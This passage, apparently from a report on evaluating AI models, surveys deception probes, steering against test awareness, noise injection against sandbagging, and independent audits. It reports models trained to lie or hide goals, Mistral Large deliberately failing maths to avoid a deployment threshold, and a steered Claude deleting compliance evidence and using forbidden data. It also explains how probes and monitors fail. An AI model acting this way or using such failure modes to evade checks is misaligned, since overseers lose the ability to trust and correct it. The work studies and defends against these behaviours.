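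Finally, the assessor validates the probe on a different kind of data than it was trained on. Natarajan and colleagues' results show why this is necessary. Probes trained and tested on the same source had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of ten deception datasets, but a probe made with the standard recipe averaged 0.689 across the ten. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

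### Results on deception

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It made the probes from contrasts as simple as answering "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". Although these examples contained no information about the trigger, the probes predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Smith and colleagues question whether such models deceive strategically or have only learned a reflex. If it is only a reflex, the result may not carry over to a model that plans its deception.

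Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts and tested it on more realistic deception by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96, and it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. It sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

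The recall figure appears to be too high. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration answers, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer as the paper describes. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

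Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the standard recipe by using instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so an assessor should expect a lower score. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters most and building a probe for it. Running several specialised probes covers more kinds of deception but adds false alarms. Five probes that each flag 1% of harmless conversations could together flag as many as 5%.

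A change in writing style can also make a probe fail. Kumar (2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models of different sizes. All had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on examples like those in training, but when the models wrote like pirates, poets or robots, the largest model's probe did no better than chance. Adding four such styles to the training data raised the AUROC on four other styles to about 0.98, so the failure was largely due to narrow training data.

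More varied styles may not help a probe detect other kinds of deception. In the largest model, Kumar's probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK. Reversing its scores would have given 0.853, so the activations contained a usable signal. But an assessor without labelled examples of the new kind of deception can't know that the scores need reversing.

### Lies that come from training

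Most of these experiments used instructions or scenarios to get models to deceive. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might look different internally. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, starting from two of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English.

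To create each model, the researchers described the hidden behaviour in its instructions and collected its answers to about 2,000 questions. They had a second model lightly edit the answers, then trained the first model on them without the description. They then checked whether the belief affected behaviour in new situations, such as a French translation in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. In 78% of these cases, the newer Qwen model used the gender it had been trained to assume. On 94% of new maths questions, the models with the maths behaviour reasoned about underperforming.

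They compared the standard probe with two alternatives. One, called Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The other needs no activations. It asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
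|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The standard probe's AUROC of 0.75 suggests that it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on Alpaca was in the wrong place. If the probe flagged 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies.

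The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed the model to lie about gender, the standard probe still performed at chance, so it was poorly suited to this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85 on the same lies, which suggests training caused its decline.

A language model that read the chain of thought was best at detecting trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers discarded examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A model that writes down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does, would give this method less evidence.

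Larger models don't seem to be harder to read in general. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for trained lies.

A lie detector can provide leads for an audit, where even a moderate signal helps, or support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal". Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal. The model denies it, and a probe with a 1% false positive rate does not flag the denial. If the probe catches 71% of lies, which corresponds to the 0.85 in the table, the chance falls to 3.2%. If it catches 5%, the chance falls only to 9.6%. Current probes can therefore provide leads, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model trained to lie is telling the truth.

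### Google's probes for Gemini

Probes already run in a commercial product, though for an easier task than detecting a model's intentions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. This task is easier because security experts can label a request by reading it, while nobody can label a model's intentions so directly.

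Long prompts were the main difficulty. The simplest probe averages over every token, so an attack of 100 tokens hidden in a prompt of 900,000 tokens hardly changes the score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but creates many chances for a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result as its score. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read each prompt and classified it.

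| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses attacks that a model rewrote as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

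The validation was stricter than in most deception studies. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test sets contained different kinds of prompts from the other two. For example, the selected probe was tested on long prompts but trained on none. To choose the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms disrupt ordinary use.

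The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. The best arrangement, in which the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8%, had a lower overall error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The results informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

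### Ten deceptive conversations in a million

A probe needs a second stage of review when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate runs on a million conversations, of which ten are deceptive. It would flag nine or ten of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. At ten minutes per conversation, people would need almost 1,700 hours to read everything it flagged.

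An alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is deceptive by a factor equal to the probe's recall divided by its false positive rate, here 0.95/0.01 = 95. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so an alarm would have to multiply them by about 100,000 to be right half the time.

Now suppose a language model reviews the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the deceptive ones. How much work remains for people depends on how many harmless ones it also keeps.

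| Arrangement | False alarms | Deceptive conversations flagged | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,000 | 9.5 | about 1,050 |
| Second stage keeps 10% of the false alarms | 1,000 | 8.6 | about 118 |
| Second stage keeps 1% of the false alarms | 100 | 8.6 | about 13 |

In the last case, people have to read about 109 conversations, which takes 18 hours. The second row may be more realistic, because a reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations will probably wrongly flag a larger share of those the probe has selected. These include fiction, role-play and talk of lying, which can mislead both the probe and the reviewer.

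The second stage also has to be able to recognise the deception the probe found. Suppose six of the ten deceptive conversations show no sign of deception in the text. A second stage that reads only the text will discard all six, however good the probe is, and about three of the ten will be flagged by both stages. The second stage therefore needs other evidence, which it could get by asking the model follow-up questions, rerunning the situation with small changes, checking the model's claims against tool records, or applying a probe trained on different data.

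Alternatively, the assessor could raise the probe's threshold, but this lowers recall and is hard to do accurately. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only 100 false alarms in a million conversations. However, the assessor would need a sample of 100,000 conversations from ordinary traffic to expect even ten above that threshold.

### Searching without choosing a label

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Other methods are designed to describe activations without a label chosen in advance, so an auditor can use them to discover what to test for.

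One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few of many thousands of directions, called sparse features. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "flattery". These names are interpretations and can be wrong. An auditor can then see which features are active when the model answers a suspicious question. Cooney and colleagues list active features among the possible signs of what a model believes, but note that reliable and general evidence from a model's internals is hard to get.

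In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that produces words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. For activations *h*, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

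softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)).

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is generally ready to talk about from how it uses a concept in one context.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time, and the researchers call the combinations they can form the *J-space*. The active words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or search results with hidden instructions, the lens showed that it had noticed them. The words included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that tended to write malicious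 code. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared during some safety tests.

Such words give an auditor leads to investigate. If the auditor takes the top ten words for each token at each layer, a 2,000-token conversation in a 60-layer model yields 1.2 million words. Some will look sinister by chance or because the conversation is about crime. The auditor should look for the same words in harmless conversations on the same subject, then check any difference with a new probe or a behavioural test.

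The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic notes in its summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. A lie that the model had learned as a reflex might therefore not appear there. The method seems best suited to detecting deception that requires deliberate reasoning, which is the kind that worries Smith and colleagues most.

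### What probes miss

A probe for lying can miss harm that involves no lie. A model might mislead with true statements, or do damage openly because nobody asked about it. Cooney and colleagues also think developers could produce a model that, even if honest, isn't aware enough of its harmful goal to report it. No lie detector would find that goal, because the model wouldn't be lying.

A probe can also track the wrong property. When instructed to lie, Kumar's models still gave the correct answer in 29–41% of examples. The probes scored these examples almost exactly as they scored the real lies, so the probes had probably learned to detect the instruction or the intention to follow it. A model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction. Assessors can check for this problem with examples that separate the property from features that usually accompany it, such as honest answers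 after an instruction to deceive, sincere statements in the style of a pirate, and factual articles about fraud.

A probe that detects deception accurately may not show what causes it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that it can be possible to detect deception in a model's activations without being able to control it. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

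Further training changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted to one version may work poorly on the next. Developers should recalibrate and revalidate the probe after each update, and refit it if necessary. Refitting may not be enough, since Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes to each of the models they had trained to lie and still got poor results.

All these checks are affected by the lack of a collection of capable models known to have strategically deceived their developers. Smith and colleagues describe three ways that the available substitutes can be mislabelled as strategic deception. The model may be following a learned reflex, it may be playing a role it was asked to play, or the prompt may have changed its beliefs, so that its false statement is sincere.

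Cooney and colleagues found signs of such errors in existing data. In 34% of one set of supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most of them, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

Training a probe to detect lies involves a circularity that better data can't fully remove. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believes, which already requires some working way to detect lies. The labelled examples therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and probes may do worse on the rest.

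### Keeping the probe out of training

A system trained against a probe can learn to evade it, and a low score then no longer shows that the property the probe is meant to detect is absent. Developers should therefore keep any probe they rely on for assessment out of training.

FAR.AI is more optimistic than many about this problem, arguing that ordinary training puts less pressure on a model's internal representations than on its outputs, and that a model can't easily replace representations it needs for other work. Even if that is right, an assessor needs at least one probe whose scores have not shaped the model. This rules out using its scores to choose which of several versions to release, because that choice favours versions whose problems the probe happens to miss.

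### What probes cost

Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders lack for a closed model unless the developer grants it.

Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but training one can require much more resources. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a single layer of a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B would produce almost 10 gigabytes of activations. Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. Their better probe designs were nearly as accurate when trained without long prompts.

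Labelling data takes expert time. Google's security specialists labelled both attacks and harmless requests that resembled them. For their tests with prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, then used about 5,000 examples for evaluation and another 3,000 for choosing settings.

Probing also needs staff who understand both the model and the statistics. The threshold error in the 2025 study came from the order in which the code took an average and a percentile, and nobody noticed it until another team rebuilt the method. An organisation that relies on a probe should therefore have a second team reproduce the probe's error rates from the raw activations.

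## Changing internal activations during a test

A probe can show that a model represents a situation as a test, but not whether the representation affects its behaviour. To find out, an assessor can change the activations to weaken the representation, then rerun the test. If misconduct rises, the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. A related method adds random noise to the model's weights, which can raise the score of a model that is sandbagging. These changes last only as long as the test, unlike training that permanently removes test-related information.

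### Steering against evaluation awareness

The assessor first needs a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use, which contrasting examples can supply, as they do for a probe. One of the directions in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) is the difference between the model's activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". While the model takes the test, software subtracts a fixed amount of the direction at every token:

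*h′* = *h* − *αm* **v**/‖**v**‖.

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token, **v** is the direction and ‖**v**‖ is its length. The average length of the activations at that layer is *m*, and *α* sets the strength. If *m* is 80 and *α* is 0.25, the software moves the activations 20 units away from "test".

If *α* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used 0.25 at the middle layer, roughly the highest strength that rarely produced strange output. This limits the damage to the model, but it doesn't ensure that the activations match those in real use. Suppose activations along the direction average 30 in tests and 10 in real use. Subtracting 20 makes the averages match, while subtracting 50 gives −20, a value the model may never have in real use. Assessors should therefore measure activations along the direction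 in real conversations too.

The assessor then repeats the test with random directions of equal size, because any large disturbance might make a model misbehave. Ten random directions are too few for a firm conclusion, because even an awareness direction no different from the others would have a 1 in 11 chance of producing the most misconduct. The assessor needs at least 19 to reduce that chance to 5%, and more if they try several awareness directions and report the best.

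The assessor should also make the random directions in a similar way to the awareness direction. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made them from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. For Sonnet 4.5, it used ten randomly chosen sparse features. It gave these the same size as the sparse features related to awareness, but didn't match them to the four directions it had made from sentence pairs.

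### What Anthropic found

Anthropic tried 14 directions on Sonnet 4.5. Ten were sparse features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from sentence pairs. The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model had a chance to do something seriously wrong.

| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
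| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | at most a few per cent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the main test, all 14 directions reduced written remarks about being tested, but most either did not raise misconduct or raised it to at most 5%. The ten random directions produced no misconduct, which is good evidence that some of the 14 had a specific effect. However, the 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates that direction's effect. An assessor can avoid this bias by choosing the direction on half of the scenarios and measuring misconduct on the other half. The rise on the research scenarios was one or a few runs out of 50, which could be chance.

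Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached without steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests but that the model had also improved. This is supported by the fact that steering an earlier version from the same training run raised its misconduct considerably more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate.

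To check whether the features steered in these experiments also matter in normal operation, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the awareness features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, but the finished model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. One of the new steering directions averaged contrasts between system prompts from Hua and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). This kind of steering aims to make a model that is aware of evaluations behave as it would in deployment. In a blackmail scenario, misconduct rose slightly under some awareness directions but not under random ones. It didn't change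 in two other scenario sets. In longer automated audits, the awareness directions raised misconduct modestly, but random directions had a similar, weaker effect, so part of the rise came from disturbing the activations at all. Anthropic judged that awareness affected behaviour less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the directions and tests differed between the two models.

The 2026 results are similar for most models. Anthropic found that steering moderately increased misconduct in an early version of Mythos Preview, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, but the rate stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6 without steering. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 may be an exception, since steering reportedly increased its deception more than in earlier models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal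 representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### When misconduct rises

If steering raises misconduct well above the rate seen with random directions, the original test probably made the model look better than it is. The new rate is still a poor forecast of misconduct in real use, because the test scenarios are rarer there and the steered activations may not match those that occur in either a test or a real task.

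Misconduct under steering may also result from general damage to the model. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 learns that a compliance check will uncover its misconduct and that it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. With steering, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic points out that misconduct without such reasoning is unusual, and that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning or led it to take every available action.

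Damage is a less convincing explanation for another case. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do not use". It wrote that it was violating the policy to improve performance, so it had clearly understood the rule.

Assessors can check whether steering has damaged the model by giving it ordinary tasks with known answers. If the model scores 90% without steering and 70% with it, a rise in misconduct is hard to interpret. Even if it scores 89% with steering, it could be damaged in ways those tasks don't detect.

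Steering can also cause misconduct by changing something unrelated to tests, such as the model's mood. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that steering Mythos Preview toward feeling peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A direction meant to represent "this is not a test" might also make the model more relaxed. Random directions probably wouldn't reveal this, so an assessor should add controls that change the model's mood or caution without referring to tests.

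A harder problem is that suspicion is useful outside tests. A model that suppresses its sense that something is fake may also become worse at noticing fraudulent requests. This would fit the results for Mythos Preview, where cooperation with misuse increased the most. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same in real use. The test without steering would then have given a fair result, and steering would have removed a defence that the model also uses outside tests.

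thezvi thinks this should not be very difficult to test. One way would be to replay real attempts at misuse from the developer's logs. Suppose the model originally refused 95% of them, and it refuses 95% again in an unsteered replay but only 80% with steering. The suspicion was then protecting the model in real use as well. If steering lowers refusals only in invented scenarios, the original test results were probably too favourable.

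The model need not be scheming for any of this to happen. As Anthropic notes, recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. An assessor faces much the same problem either way, because a model that needs this reminder may not get one in real use.

### When nothing changes

If steering doesn't change the result, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises the test. But the assessor may instead have subtracted the wrong direction, subtracted too little of the right one, or left other representations of the test in place. Anthropic suspects that awareness of being tested involves many dimensions. Some features might affect only whether the model mentions a test, which would explain why all 14 directions reduced Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested but only some increased its misconduct.

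A fall in written remarks about being tested is therefore not enough to show that steering worked. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced these remarks but had little effect on unexpressed awareness, according to thezvi's account of Anthropic's findings. Assessors should also check the steered model with a separate probe and ask it to sort transcripts into tests and real use. If it sorts them as well as before, steering hasn't removed its ability to recognise tests. Subtracting several directions together might help, but it disturbs the model more.

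The best way to check the method is to try it on models trained to misbehave only when they don't recognise a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is like this. If the method exposes only 30% of such models, seeing no change in the new model's behaviour lowers that estimate to 15%. If it exposes 90%, the estimate falls to 2.4%. Both figures assume that the method never increases misconduct in a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests. The trained models should differ in how they learned the behaviour, because a method may work on only one kind.

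Anthropic also used steering to look for sandbagging. It suppressed both test awareness and the tendency to refuse in Opus 4.5 while the model answered questions about practical biology, and found no significant change in the score. This is mildly reassuring, but only if the steering directions correspond to test awareness and refusal.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection changes a model at random, so it doesn't require a direction. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that random changes should make an honest model perform worse, or at least not much better, but may disrupt whatever holds down a sandbagging model's score before they destroy the ability itself.

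The researchers add random noise to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They increase σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, run the test at each step, and repeat the process with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculate the improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. An outside assessor could ask the developer to add the noise and report the scores, without seeing the weights.

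On school science, general knowledge, hazardous knowledge and maths questions, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. Researchers had instructed most of the sandbagging models to answer incorrectly. Two were *password-locked*, meaning researchers had trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

In a more realistic case, the language model Mistral Large was encouraged to do as well as possible, but then read in a developer's note that a high arithmetic score would prevent its deployment. It solved only 20 of 30 school maths problems, and wrote in its reasoning that it was answering incorrectly to stay below the threshold. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the note.

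Tice and colleagues argued that such gains are distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. However, the ratio cannot rise much when the sandbagging is mild. A model that scores 80% cannot have a ratio above 1.25, even if it could answer every question. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 noisy versions, and some of these may beat an honest model's score by luck. A 100-question test needs about 50,000 answers, so the method takes a lot of computation for long agentic tasks.

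### The UK sandbagging games

A year later, the UK's AISI tested noise injection and other methods against people trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating a weaker model, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

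In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. One of the honest models was a small standard Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

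| Method | Result for the two sandbaggers | Problem with honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised moderate suspicion of Oak | Often looked suspicious |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Cedar's scores little | Some improved more than Cedar |
| Deception probes | Scores clearly higher for Cedar; no use for Oak | Double negatives set off the probes |
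| Training on one correct example of the tested task | Restored the full performance of both | Some improved too |
| Training on a different task | Worked for Cedar but not Oak | One improved as much as from direct training |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |
| Noise injection, tried after the game | Small, inconsistent gains | Gains without sandbagging too |

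In the noise experiments, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. If these spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are normally distributed, the AUROC is only about 0.66. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen ratios of about 2 with models that had only been told to sandbag. The red team's training seems to have made the underperformance harder to disrupt. Oak also had less room to improve, because the password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 percentage points.

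A small rise in score after adding noise is therefore weak evidence that the model was sandbagging, because the original prompt may not have brought out its full ability. Either way, the first score was too low, which is what matters to an assessor who wants to know how dangerous the model could be. A model whose score doesn't rise could still be hiding an ability that the noise destroyed or failed to bring out.

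Training on one correct example worked better. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single solution written by a stronger model, then used the version with the highest score. The team correctly identified Cedar from its gains, but ran out of time to do the same for tasks that use tools, so it missed Oak. When the researchers later trained Oak this way, its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points, much more than the 13 points that the password unlocked. The training must therefore have added ability or brought out some that the password did not. An honest model also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which made it look dishonest.

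Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether a model was sandbagging. The assessor then reports the higher score. The training requires correct examples of the tested task, which may not exist for open-ended research. Examples from another model may also disrupt how a reasoning model works. Password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore to full performance. A model that sandbags to pursue a goal could perform well on tasks it recognises as training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

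## Independent audits: access, independence and the right to publish

Most of the methods described so far need something only the developer has, such as the model's weights, its training records or logs of real use. The developer can apply these methods itself, but it wants to release the model, and outsiders can't tell how carefully it tested. In an independent audit, people who don't work for the developer examine the system, or the developer's claims about it, and report what they find.

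Outsiders bring different assumptions. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, outside investigators reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about its agents' goals. An auditor with no stake in the release has less reason to excuse borderline offences, and one who can read the developer's records can compare them with its public statements.

The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests it abandoned and what worries its staff, and an auditor starts with none of this knowledge. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators aims to narrow this gap. But an auditor can learn everything the developer knows and still not understand the model. If the developer is wrong about why its model behaves well, an auditor who relies on its files will probably be wrong too, so auditors need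 to run their own experiments as well as read documents. Even then, a model that recognises the developer's tests may also recognise the auditor's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about other settings.

### Choosing the claims

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to test. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess, each of which requires different evidence.

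| Claim | What an auditor needs to test it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, scoring rules and records of changes made during training |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The model itself, and a way to check whether it recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use, from which the auditor draws at random |
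| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Raw reasoning, the monitors, and known cases to try them on |

A single confirmed case of subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but finding none in a sample only puts an upper bound on the rate. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no subversion, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

Whoever chooses which claims an audit tests influences its result. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run. That choice seems reasonable because a very large run is likely to produce a very capable model. But a developer with the same freedom could instead offer the run with the least misbehaviour and receive a report that is accurate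 but misleads its readers.

Auditors can publish what they asked to examine and how the developer answered. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected the lab's conclusions.

### Levels of access

The simplest access is through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Each further level of access lets the auditor check more.

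| Access | What it adds | What the auditor still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| API to the released model | Tests of behaviour | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| API with raw reasoning and a version without safeguards | Written signs of test awareness; abilities that safeguards conceal | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights and activations | Probes, steering, added noise and further training | What the developer rewarded |
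| Training data and records | The likely origin of a behaviour | Problems that staff noticed but did not record |
| Staff, internal messages and code | Abandoned tests, private doubts and everyday practice | Whatever staff are afraid or forbidden to discuss |

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had API access to the final version and a "railfree" version, as well as to the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR could therefore test the model in several ways, but it had to rely on OpenAI for information about how the model was made.

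Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compared auditing teams with different access to a model. Researchers at Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the biases. It also exploited some that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

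Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

This is suggestive, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The three successful teams also had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The researchers had planted the objective with documents that describe it, which an auditor can find by searching. An objective that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might leave no such text. The methods that deep access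 makes possible can also fail. In the UK's sandbagging games, a team that could probe and retrain the models classified only two of five correctly.

Auditors should also ask for a full index of the records and draw a sample from it themselves. Suppose 400 internal documents bear on a claim and eight of them contradict it. An auditor who draws 100 at random has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the eight, but if the developer chooses the 100, the auditor may see none, whether the developer is hiding something or merely thinks the eight are unimportant.

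### Before release or during training

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. These tests usually take place shortly before release, when the auditor has little time and the developer can change little in response. Apollo, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether or how it changed during training. OpenAI's researchers could follow the rise and later fall in o3's reasoning about oversight because they had versions of the model saved at different stages.

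Audits tied to releases also miss models that a developer uses only internally. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Such a model can write code and run experiments inside the company for months before any public test.

The drawback of early audits is that if the developer uses the findings to correct the model, the same tests can no longer show whether the correction worked more generally. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This may well make the models safer, but someone else should then assess the finished model with methods that were not used in its training.

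### Who chooses and pays the auditor

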